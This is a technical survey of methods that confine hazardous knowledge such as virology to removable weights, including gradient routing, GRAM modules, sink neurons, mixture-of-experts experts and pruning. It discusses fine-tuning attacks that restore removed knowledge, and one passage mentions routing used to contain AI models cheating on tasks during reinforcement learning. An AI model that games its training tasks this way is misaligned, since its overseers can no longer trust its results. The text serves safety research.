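A developer can train a model on all the data, including virology, while controlling which weights learn from which text. If the model's knowledge of virology ends up in a small, known set of weights, the developer can switch them off for most users and leave them on for a vaccine laboratory. In models with up to five billion weights, this method has removed capabilities about as well as filtering the relevant text out of the training data, judged by how well the models predict text. There is much less evidence about its effect on reasoning.

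### Choosing which weights an example can change

In ordinary training, each example can adjust every weight that contributed to the prediction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict this. They apply a mask m to chosen activations:

output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here a is the activation, and stop(a) has the same value but passes no gradient back. The output equals a whatever m is, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. The weights that produced a can learn from the example when m is 1 but not when it is 0. To collect virology knowledge in 80 neurons, a developer would set m to 1 for those neurons and 0 for the others on text about virology, and to 1 for all neurons on other text.

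Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and penalized the network for using more numbers than it needed. They then trained a second network to rebuild the images from the 5-to-9 half alone. It succeeded for those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by itself, since an ordinary network trained on only five of the digits learns a code that also works well for the other five.

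Cloud and colleagues found that routing also affected examples they had not routed. In a language model with 303 million weights, they sent the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. They suggest that the routed examples create features in the chosen weights that also help to predict related text. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn.

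If absorption is reliable, routing could work even when a developer has labelled only some of the dangerous text. Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories, using a model with 28 million weights. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests or trees, about a fifth of the stories, and they varied how much of this set was labelled. When the labels were incomplete, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. Filtering withstood retraining better when the whole set was labelled. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

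Their test on virology separated the capability from the rest of the model less cleanly. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then briefly trained the model on web text to repair it, and retrained it on two hazardous biology texts. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The biology figure was still 0.17 when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words. But the gap is small for a method meant to keep virology away from the public.

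### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of individual weights instead of blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation. Its method, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for the weights that the forbidden text shouldn't change. Blocking the gradient at the activation also stops it from travelling through that neuron to earlier layers, which changes what those layers learn. The second matrix of the feed-forward layer, which carries the neuron's output back to the residual stream, can still learn from the forbidden text under that approach.

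The developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the forget set, and the training program treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | During prediction | During learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | All weights are on | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as retain set | Reserved weights are off | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights are on | All weights change |

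Switching off the reserved weights on some examples from the retain set trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

To study labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish children's stories and tried to remove Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it the remaining weights learned:

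leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

The training data for a model with 64 million weights included 144 million Spanish tokens that had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7% of the unlabeled tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but all of these models are tiny.

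The same experiment gives more direct evidence of absorption. The researchers switched off all masking and measured how strongly new text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish text would mostly have changed the reserved weights, and English text mostly the others.

The method also needs more computing power. When 1% of the Spanish text was left unlabelled, selective masking removed the model's Spanish ability nearly as well as a perfect filter would have, but the model's English was only as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

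A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which assigns a topic to a whole article, so plenty of biology remained in articles about other subjects. Shilov and colleagues compared selective masking with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed each result as the share of the original computing power that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

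| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4–5% | 4–5% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |

The filtered models exceeded 100% on general knowledge because they were trained on more general-knowledge articles with the computing power that filtering freed. Selective masking removed the most biology, but it harmed neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did, even though both used the same labels. This may be partly because the reserved weights also absorb the biology in medical articles, so deleting them makes the model worse at medicine.

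In the relearning test, the model trained with selective masking needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered one 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU only 13 million. The masked model was slightly worse in general, which could explain some of its resistance. Compared with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, it took about as long to catch up as the weakly filtered one. It regained some biology faster at first, so part of the removal was probably superficial.

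In this version, selective masking mostly serves as a substitute for filtering and doesn't give the developer a useful switch. Even with the reserved weights on, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. A looser setting, with more reserved neurons and less masking, raised this to 70%, and deleting the reserved weights then lowered it to 12%. A developer who wants to sell the virology capability as well as be able to remove it has to accept somewhat weaker isolation.

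Masking also has to begin before the model learns the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same rule to an already trained model, which still answered 68.4% of the WMDP hazard questions correctly after deletion. Masking kept new knowledge out of the original weights but did not remove the knowledge already there.

### How GRAM builds detachable modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio and Anthropic published in July 2026, are an attempt to get a good model with the modules on and a safe one with them off. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

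h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core and the other E's are modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If the virology module is on and the other three are off, the output is the core's output plus the virology module's. The developer sets the values of m. All users share the same attention heads.

Training alternates between batches of general text and batches from the restricted subjects:

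- On a core batch, the core is on and learns. With probability p_cr, the program also switches on one randomly chosen module, which learns from the general text too.
- On an auxiliary batch, such as virology, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns, but the core and the other shared weights learn only with probability p_as.

The setting p_as trades isolation against quality. Roland and colleagues measured this on children's stories with a score called the compute ratio:

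compute ratio = steps an ordinary model took to reach this loss ÷ steps in its full training

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off has the same virology loss as the ordinary model had at step 6,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio is then 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. In practice, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the ordinary model's losses and use it to find the matching step. They can extend the curve past the end of training, so the ratio can exceed 1.

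Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is grammar and general scientific vocabulary, which it learns from other text. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model keeps 60% of its knowledge of virology. It is more useful to compare the ratio with that of a model trained without virology papers.

As p_as rose from 0 to 1, the ratio for retained topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. At p_as = 1, fine-tuning restored the removed topics almost completely, bringing their ratio to 0.97.

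The other setting, p_cr, affects how well the core works with and without the modules. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on its own but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never been trained on general text and interfered with the core. At 1, the core depended on having a module on and scored only 0.79 without one. With values between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 either way. Raising p_cr also made the modules less specialised, and the ratio for retained topics fell from 1.05 to 0.92. The researchers recommend moderate values of both settings.

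### Stories, viruses and Lisp

The main story experiment trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had their own module. The researchers compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data. One was trained only on the other 44 topics, and the remaining four were each trained on those 44 plus one of the four topics.

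| Method | Other 44 topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model therefore nearly matched five filtered ones. In one test story, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his house before dawn. The model had him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The story still made sense without the module, but the explanation for the noise was more familiar.

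The method also worked with more modules. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed around 0.9 for retained topics and between about 0.65 and 0.74 for removed topics.

A more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights. Its general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each made up about 0.25% of the text. The researchers included scientific papers in the general text so that a module couldn't lower the loss just by learning how papers are laid out.

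Averaged over five settings (all modules off, or only one on), GRAM was about as good as separately filtered models at keeping and removing subjects. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens of a removed subject restored about as little of it in GRAM as in the filtered models, but undid most of the maximum-entropy unlearning. Switching a module off raised the loss on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission" but hardly changed it on ordinary ones. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 made it possible to turn the module on gradually without affecting the loss on general text.

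These results are surprising because the core trained on about half of the virology batches (p_as was 0.5) and still didn't seem to learn much virology. The virology module was on during those batches and had presumably already corrected most of the errors that required specialist knowledge.

GRAM had an advantage in retaining the restricted subjects because its training drew text from them three or four times as often as the ordinary model's did, and used correspondingly less general text. Roland and colleagues now think a better training procedure would make this extra sampling unnecessary. The core score is an average, so damage to a neighbouring subject might not show up in it.

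### Adapters on a filtered model

A simpler way to get detachable parts is to train a model on general text only, freeze it, and then train a small add-on for each restricted subject. Roland and colleagues used low-rank adapters (LoRA) as the add-ons. Like the corrections in *SCALPEL*, these adapters add a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module.

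In the 800-million-weight experiment, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. They removed subjects well because deleting an adapter leaves a model that never trained on the subject, as filtering does. They probably kept subjects well partly because there was little specialist text, about 40 million tokens per subject, which a low-rank adapter has room to learn. The researchers warn that adapters might fall behind with more data and longer training.

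In models with 100 million weights, GRAM worked about equally well with feed-forward or low-rank modules, and so did training add-ons afterwards. When and how the add-ons were trained made more difference than their shape.

One such difference appeared when several add-ons were on at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never been trained with all four on. Turning on all four adapters made the model worse at every subject. Each adapter had learned separately to correct the base model, so their corrections may interfere when added together. GRAM's modules are trained on some general text, which may teach them not to disturb it, but Roland and colleagues say they don't have a clear explanation.

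Because the modules can be combined, one training run with four modules gives 16 possible settings, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model. The researchers report results for six of these settings: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

### Training with half the labels

The other difference appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a model with 400 million weights. With filtering and adapters, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so the core model learned from any virology it contained. With GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it.

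With all the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, with a ratio of 0.96 compared with 0.99. The unlabelled virology evidently went mostly into the virology module, as expected from absorption.

GRAM's ability to work with incomplete labels is the strongest argument for it over filtering, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the missing labels were a random half of the data, and a real classifier's mistakes are not random. It might recognise ordinary virology papers and consistently miss laboratory protocols written in an unusual style. The labelled text would then be less similar to the missed text, and absorption might be weaker. The researchers list this as an open question. They also had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their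 usual relative size to get good results, so the method needs some tuning when labels are incomplete.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping the restricted subjects at 1% of the amount of general text. They compared GRAM and adapters with a filtered model that kept only virology. At every size, both methods gave results close to filtering, and all three removed more as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones gain more from specialist text.

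These scores are relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The danger depends on a model's absolute ability in virology, not on how far it falls short of an ordinary model of the same size.

Removal also appeared harder to reverse in larger models, but this trend partly reflects the design of the test. The attacker always fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per restricted subject. That was about a fifth of what the smallest model's training data contained on each subject (about 2.4 million tokens), but only 0.2% of what the largest model's contained (about 250 million). A determined attacker would collect more text for a larger model.

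At 5 billion weights, GRAM's virology score with the module on was much higher than the trend predicted, and the researchers think a change in procedure was the cause. Large batches don't fit in a computer's memory, so the program adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in an update were of the same kind. This made the modules learn less well, so the researchers showed them specialist text more often. At 5 billion weights, they mixed different kinds of batch in each update and kept every module's gradients separate. The modules then learned better, but the researchers forgot to reduce the extra specialist text.

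A single run at 200 million weights supports this explanation. Changing the procedure raised the ratio for retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio for removed subjects at about 0.7. The anomaly therefore probably does not mean that GRAM suddenly improves at 5 billion weights. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, so we cannot tell how much their results would vary between runs.

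### Confining single facts

Giving each of millions of documents its own module would be impractical. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let documents share neurons in different combinations. They trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determined a random set of 100 sinks, which were on whenever the model trained on that article.

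Each sink neuron is therefore used for about 75,000 articles, and only the combination of sinks is specific to one article. Two articles share on average 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer. The researchers don't block any gradients. They argue that a fact found in only one article ends up in that article's sinks because training on other articles keeps changing the shared neurons but interferes much less with the sinks. Once the sinks can predict the fact, training no longer pushes the shared neurons to learn it. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

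To remove an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article instead. They tested its knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions and counted a fact as known if the right answer was more probable than the average of several plausible wrong ones. The model lost most facts that only the removed article contained but kept those that also appeared in other articles. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO reduced knowledge from similar articles about as fast as knowledge from the target article.

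Ghosal and colleagues also treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source in a collection of web text. With the books' sinks switched off, the model continued the opening line about the Dursleys with a report of a city council meeting. When fine-tuned on part of the books, it learned the rest no faster than a model that had never seen them. Ten steps of fine-tuning, however, were enough to reverse NPO.

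This protection fails if someone switches the sinks back on, which anyone with the weights could do. A developer can instead permanently set the sinks to zero, but that works better for a few sources than for many. Each article uses 1/80 of the pool, so deleting 80 unrelated articles would zero about 63% of the pool and damage the model's memory of every other article.

The method is also better at removing facts than expertise. If each virology paper were a separate source, the shared neurons would learn whatever many of the papers had in common, which is most of a virologist's expertise. To make that expertise removable, the developer would have to define virology as a single source before training, much as GRAM does. Ghosal and colleagues have not found a way to handle removal requests that don't match the sources they chose.

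### Overlap, loss and later training

All of these methods still have trouble with subjects that share content, such as virology and immunology. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that routing can't avoid the resulting trade-off and hope only to make it less severe. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this overlap a deeper open problem that also affects filtering.

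Almost all the evidence is also about loss, but a model can predict general text nearly as well as before and still have become worse at a long chain of inference, where one wrong step spoils the answer. Roland and colleagues didn't test GRAM on reasoning tasks. Ghosal and colleagues used four standard tests, on which their model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary one averaged 55.5%. But on one of the four, which has two options per question, the models scored 53% and 51%, hardly better than guessing. The models, like those in the filtering experiments, are too weak to show whether a strong model's reasoning would survive.

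No one has tested whether GRAM's modules stay separate after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training changes the weights again and could add some of the modules' knowledge to the core. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) made routing work at this later stage, with removable parts added to models of up to 32 billion weights. But they used it to confine cheating on tasks, and they started from ordinary models without subject modules.

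As with filtering, a model might also work out the missing knowledge or learn it from a prompt. Roland and colleagues reply that a company running its own model could monitor for prompts full of virology, and that having the model read millions of tokens first would at least cost the user more. Nobody can monitor prompts this way once the weights are public. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

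## Do mixture-of-experts models already have usable modules?

Many large language models split their feed-forward layers into dozens or hundreds of separate networks called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. In ordinary models, experts mostly specialise in particular kinds of words and symbols, and the same experts serve many subjects, so a developer probably could not remove only a model's knowledge of virology by deleting a few of them. Researchers have trained models whose experts correspond to subjects, which usually reduces quality slightly, but there is little evidence on how easily fine-tuning could restore a capability after its experts are deleted.

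### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer processes each token in three steps:

1. A small matrix called the router turns the token's vector x into one score for each of the n experts. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities.
3. It adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability.

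With four experts, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k = 2, the result is

output = 0.5 × E₁(x) + 0.3 × E₂(x)

Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token. The attention heads work as in any other transformer.

Mixture-of-experts models are designed to reduce the computation needed for each token. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open-weight model Kimi-K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, because each layer runs 8 of its 384 routed experts.

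Without some correction, a router can come to rely on a few experts and neglect the rest. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common version:

balancing loss = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and k = 1, the loss is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1 if tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, and 4 if every token goes to the first expert with probability 1.

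This penalty makes it harder for experts to specialize by subject. Training programs often calculate it over only a few documents at a time. If one is a virology paper and all its tokens go to the same eight experts, the penalty rises, so the router learns to spread the paper's tokens across many experts. Calculating the penalty over a large and varied set of documents helps, because each document can then use a few experts as long as other documents use different ones.

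The load-balancing penalty used in training pushes the router to give every expert a similar share of all text. If a layer runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, an even share is 6.25% of tokens. Virology made up about 0.25% of the text in the main GRAM experiment, so an expert that handled only virology would get one twenty-fifth of an even share, and the penalty would push the router to send it other subjects too.

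### What ordinary experts specialise in

Wang and colleagues took a standard mixture-of-experts model and grouped tokens by which experts processed them. The groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so a single document's tokens were spread across many groups. The researchers also compared how the model used its experts across 24 subject areas of web text. For most pairs of subjects, the cosine similarity was above 0.6, where 1 would mean the same pattern of use.

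*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes individual experts in the model ERNIE-4.5-21B. In one early layer, one expert responds to separators in code, maths and metadata, and another responds to fragments of technical, medical and programming terms. Deleting the second expert might well harm the model's performance in virology, but it would probably harm its programming too.

The experts a router chooses for a subject aren't necessarily the ones the model needs for it. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. For each of six kinds of text, the researchers picked the 16 experts (out of 128) that the model used most relative to its general use of them, and stopped the router from choosing them. They counted a group as a module if blocking it did more damage than blocking 16 random experts,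 and if the largest side effect was at most a third of the intended effect. They measured a language group's side effects on other languages, and a skill group's on other skills.

| Experts blocked | Rise in loss on that kind of text | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (maths) |
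| Maths | 0.37 | 0.08 (general) |

Blocking the sixth group, for general questions, had less effect than blocking random experts. Only the Arabic experts still passed once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Spanish and code were almost exactly on the borderline, and the result for maths depended on the measure. Blocking the maths experts hardly affected the loss on general questions, but it lowered accuracy by 16 points on a 25-question maths test and by 11 points on an 80-question general exam. The accuracy figures are rough because the tests were so small.

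Salomone and colleagues suggest that a router can easily separate a language with its own script and vocabulary, but that skills are harder to separate because they share calculations. Virology has some vocabulary of its own, but it shares most of its language and many of its concepts with the rest of biology, so it would probably separate less cleanly than Arabic.

Mixture-of-experts models differ in how much the experts they favour for languages overlap with those they favour for tasks. In Qwen3-30B, the sets of favoured experts for two languages had an overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. The nearest equivalent figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40.

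### One expert for each domain

Developers can also decide in advance what each expert is for. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) divided its training data into eight domains, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments, and gave each domain its own expert in every layer. During training, every token of a medical paper went to the medical expert. The domains shared the attention heads but no feed-forward networks.

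A user's text doesn't come with a domain label, so the model estimates one as it reads:

weight of expert j ∝ P(text so far | expert j) × P(domain j)

It then mixes the experts according to these weights. The largest version had an average perplexity of 13.4 across the eight domains, compared with 13.8 for an ordinary model with the same training time. An ordinary model that was told each text's domain also reached 13.4, so using separate experts made no difference to average quality compared with that model.

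The model did worse on some domains when it used only their own expert. Perplexity rose from 12.5 to 13.3 on news and from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit, though it fell from 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers. Gururangan and colleagues think that varied domains like news and Reddit benefit from sharing weights with other domains.

The lack of a shared core becomes a bigger problem when domains differ greatly in size, because each expert has to learn everything that feed-forward layers normally hold, including common facts and vocabulary, from its own domain. Gururangan and colleagues trained every expert on the same amount of text and assumed that each domain had enough. Their smallest domain had 700 million words, while GRAM's virology set had only about 40 million tokens, alongside 16 billion tokens of general text. If every expert got equal training, a virology expert would have to train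 on the same papers about 400 times for every pass through the general text, and if training were proportional to the data, it would hardly learn anything. Roland and colleagues avoid this by keeping a large core always on, so a module has to learn only what is specific to its subject.

Gururangan and colleagues deleted each expert in turn from their smallest model and compared the result with a model retrained without that domain. Perplexity on medical papers was 12.4 with the medical expert, 18.6 without it and 21.9 in the retrained model. The averages across all eight domains were 18.2, 28.5 and 30.6. Deletion therefore had most, but not all, of the effect of never training on the domain. The shared attention heads had still learned from the medical papers, and the researchers acknowledge that deleting an expert doesn't guarantee forgetting.

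### Experts trained apart and joined later

A developer can give a stronger guarantee if the shared weights never train on the restricted text. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed such a model for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. It takes three steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model with seven billion weights on public text.
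2. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward networks to make a new expert, and trains the copy on private data. The public expert runs alongside it, but its weights stay frozen, as do the attention heads.
3. Each owner also trains one row of the router, which determines when the model uses the new expert. The developer then joins the models by putting the experts side by side and stacking the rows.

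Training each new expert beside the same frozen expert keeps the new experts compatible with one another. The model averaged 46.7 on 24 tests with this step and 38.8 without it. Each expert also starts with all of the public model's knowledge, so it doesn't have to learn the basics from a small domain's data.

In an experiment with public text, maths, code and educational text, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after some extra tuning of the router on public data. The public model alone scored 36.9. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice as much computing power as FlexOlmo. When trained with the same computing power as FlexOlmo, on half the data, it scored 46.3. Keeping the data apart therefore had little downside in training, but the finished model takes a lot of computing power to run. The full version has eight experts and uses 20 billion weights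 for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model.

Deleting an expert and its row of the router removes every weight trained on the expert owner's data. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on other tasks.

This guarantee covers only the data, not the knowledge in it, because the public text may cover virology too. A developer who wanted to remove virology would first have to filter it out of the public text. A FlexOlmo expert is therefore much like a larger version of the adapters that Roland and colleagues trained on a filtered model, and it has the same weakness when the filter misses some virology.

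An expert can also learn skills that are useful outside its subject. On BBH, a set of 23 difficult and varied tasks, the public model scored 35.6, the maths expert alone scored 45.4, and the combined model scored 47.1. Deleting the maths expert might therefore weaken the model's reasoning in other subjects, an effect that deleting the news expert wouldn't reveal.

### Experts that form around documents

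DEMix and FlexOlmo need someone to define the domains. EMO, which Wang and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley, needs only document boundaries. For each document, the training program averages the router's probabilities over the tokens and selects the d experts with the highest averages. The router must then choose each token's eight experts from this pool. The program picks d at random for each document, from 8 to 127 (the total number of routed experts), so the model learns to work with pools of any size. It calculates the balancing loss over many documents so that the loss doesn't penalise the router for keeping to one pool within a document.

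The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Its experts formed groups for topics such as health, US politics and film reviews, and the similarity in expert use was below 0.4 for most pairs of subjects. The full model scored 42.8 on MMLU, while a standard model trained on the same data scored 42.4. On the other four benchmarks, the full model scored between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower than the standard model.

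The groups also worked without the other experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy in that subject fell by about one point. Keeping only an eighth lowered it by about three points. The same cuts lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points.

This shows that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but removing the subject requires that the model do badly on it without that group. The remaining experts might also contain a good deal of virology knowledge, as might the shared expert and the attention heads. Wang and colleagues propose switching off experts to restrict risky biomedical knowledge, but they haven't tested this. Related subjects also use similar experts in EMO, so deleting the experts used for virology could also damage the model's knowledge of immunology.

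### Experts for kinds of thinking

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided a model by kind of thinking instead of by subject in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They started from small trained models, such as Llama models with one and three billion weights, and made four copies of every layer. The copies correspond to four networks in the human brain, which handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world.

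The four experts first trained on 3,055 worked answers in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to one of them. The router then learned from the same answers which expert to use, with the other weights frozen. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The division of labour remained after this last stage, although nothing in that stage enforced it.

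The three-billion-weight model performed a little worse than an ordinary model trained on the same data, scoring 57.2% rather than 58.0% on school maths problems and 45.4% rather than 48.6% on MMLU. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced the maths scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert worsened performance on nearly everything.

These experts would be hard to use for removing knowledge. Virology needs both facts about the world and logic, so it has no expert of its own. Each expert also began as a copy of the same trained layer, so the other three may still contain much of the knowledge in a deleted one. Specialisation also depends on details of the design. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward networks, as most mixture-of-experts models do, the experts in the larger models failed to specialise.

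### What survives when half the experts go

Developers often delete experts to save memory, which provides a natural experiment on what the experts hold. The method in *REAP the Experts* runs the model on sample text and scores each expert:

score of expert j = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

Here gⱼ is the weight the router gives the expert, and ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ is the length of its output vector. The method deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router chooses from the rest. The method leaves attention and shared experts untouched (*Prune, Don't Merge*, 2026).

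Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts in several models, using mostly code as the sample text, and did no further training:

| Model | Coding, before and after | Multiple-choice questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 55.8% → 54.1% | 72.1% → 50.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 58.0% → 51.5% | 74.7% → 55.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6% → 61.9% | 75.0% → 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1% → 62.4% | 78.0% → 64.3% |

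Three of the four models could write code almost as well as before, but all of them did worse on the multiple-choice questions. Similarly, users reported in June 2026 that large models pruned on coding data could still code but had lost basic facts about famous people. Kimi-K2 also got worse at tasks that required using software tools over several turns of conversation, with its score falling from 35.5% to 16.4%.

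Coding depends on particular experts, but factual knowledge probably isn't confined to a separate set. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code to choose which experts to keep, coding ability collapsed, and some models scored zero. Yet multiple-choice scores were only slightly better than when code was used. If the facts were in experts that code doesn't use, choosing experts by their use on general text should have preserved most of the facts. More likely, the facts are spread over so many experts that losing any half of them does a lot of damage. This fits the earlier finding by Jin and colleagues that pruning harms recall from memory sooner than it harms the use of information in a prompt.

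The pruned models also did well on maths, where Qwen3-30B's score fell only from 88.7% to 85.7%. But for that test the researchers used maths problems to choose which experts to remove, so the result doesn't show that a model pruned for coding keeps its general reasoning.

### Deleting an expert to remove a capability

Pruning half the experts removes a great deal of knowledge, but it doesn't let a developer remove just one subject. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, deleting the experts used most for virology would be a coarser version of pruning neurons. It would damage whatever else those experts do and leave intact any virology knowledge stored in the other experts and the attention heads.

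Removing an expert removes a capability only to the extent that training has kept that capability out of all the other weights. FlexOlmo comes closest to this. If a model built this way had a virology expert and its public training text contained no virology, removing the expert would leave no virology in the weights. The model should then relearn the subject about as slowly as one trained on filtered data. DEMix, EMO and the brain-inspired model could keep some of a removed capability, because their shared weights train on all the data. The removal experiments on them tested the model only immediately after it lost an expert, so they are evidence that it fails the task, but not that the removal lasts.

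## Can facts be stored outside the part that reasons?

Several recent designs keep many of a model's facts in a lookup table, a bank of detachable weights or a database, and use an ordinary transformer for the rest. One such model lost most of its factual knowledge when its table was switched off, but it could still answer questions about a text it was given. The stores mainly hold facts about particular people, places and things. Expert virology also depends on concepts and methods, which mostly stay in the transformer.

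### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls the part worth keeping a "cognitive core". In a 2025 post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes it as a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model picks up knowledge during pre-training and also develops the internal algorithms behind in-context learning and problem-solving, and that these two processes are unrelated. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms. He guessed that a very good core might need only about a billion weights and would look up obscure facts.

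Karpathy also suspects that memorised knowledge makes models worse at unfamiliar problems. When he wrote an unusual program for training a chatbot, coding assistants kept trying to replace his way of synchronising several processors with the standard one. But in a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, he explained that a core is hard to train because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expected models to get larger before they got smaller, because rewriting the data in a better form would take large models.

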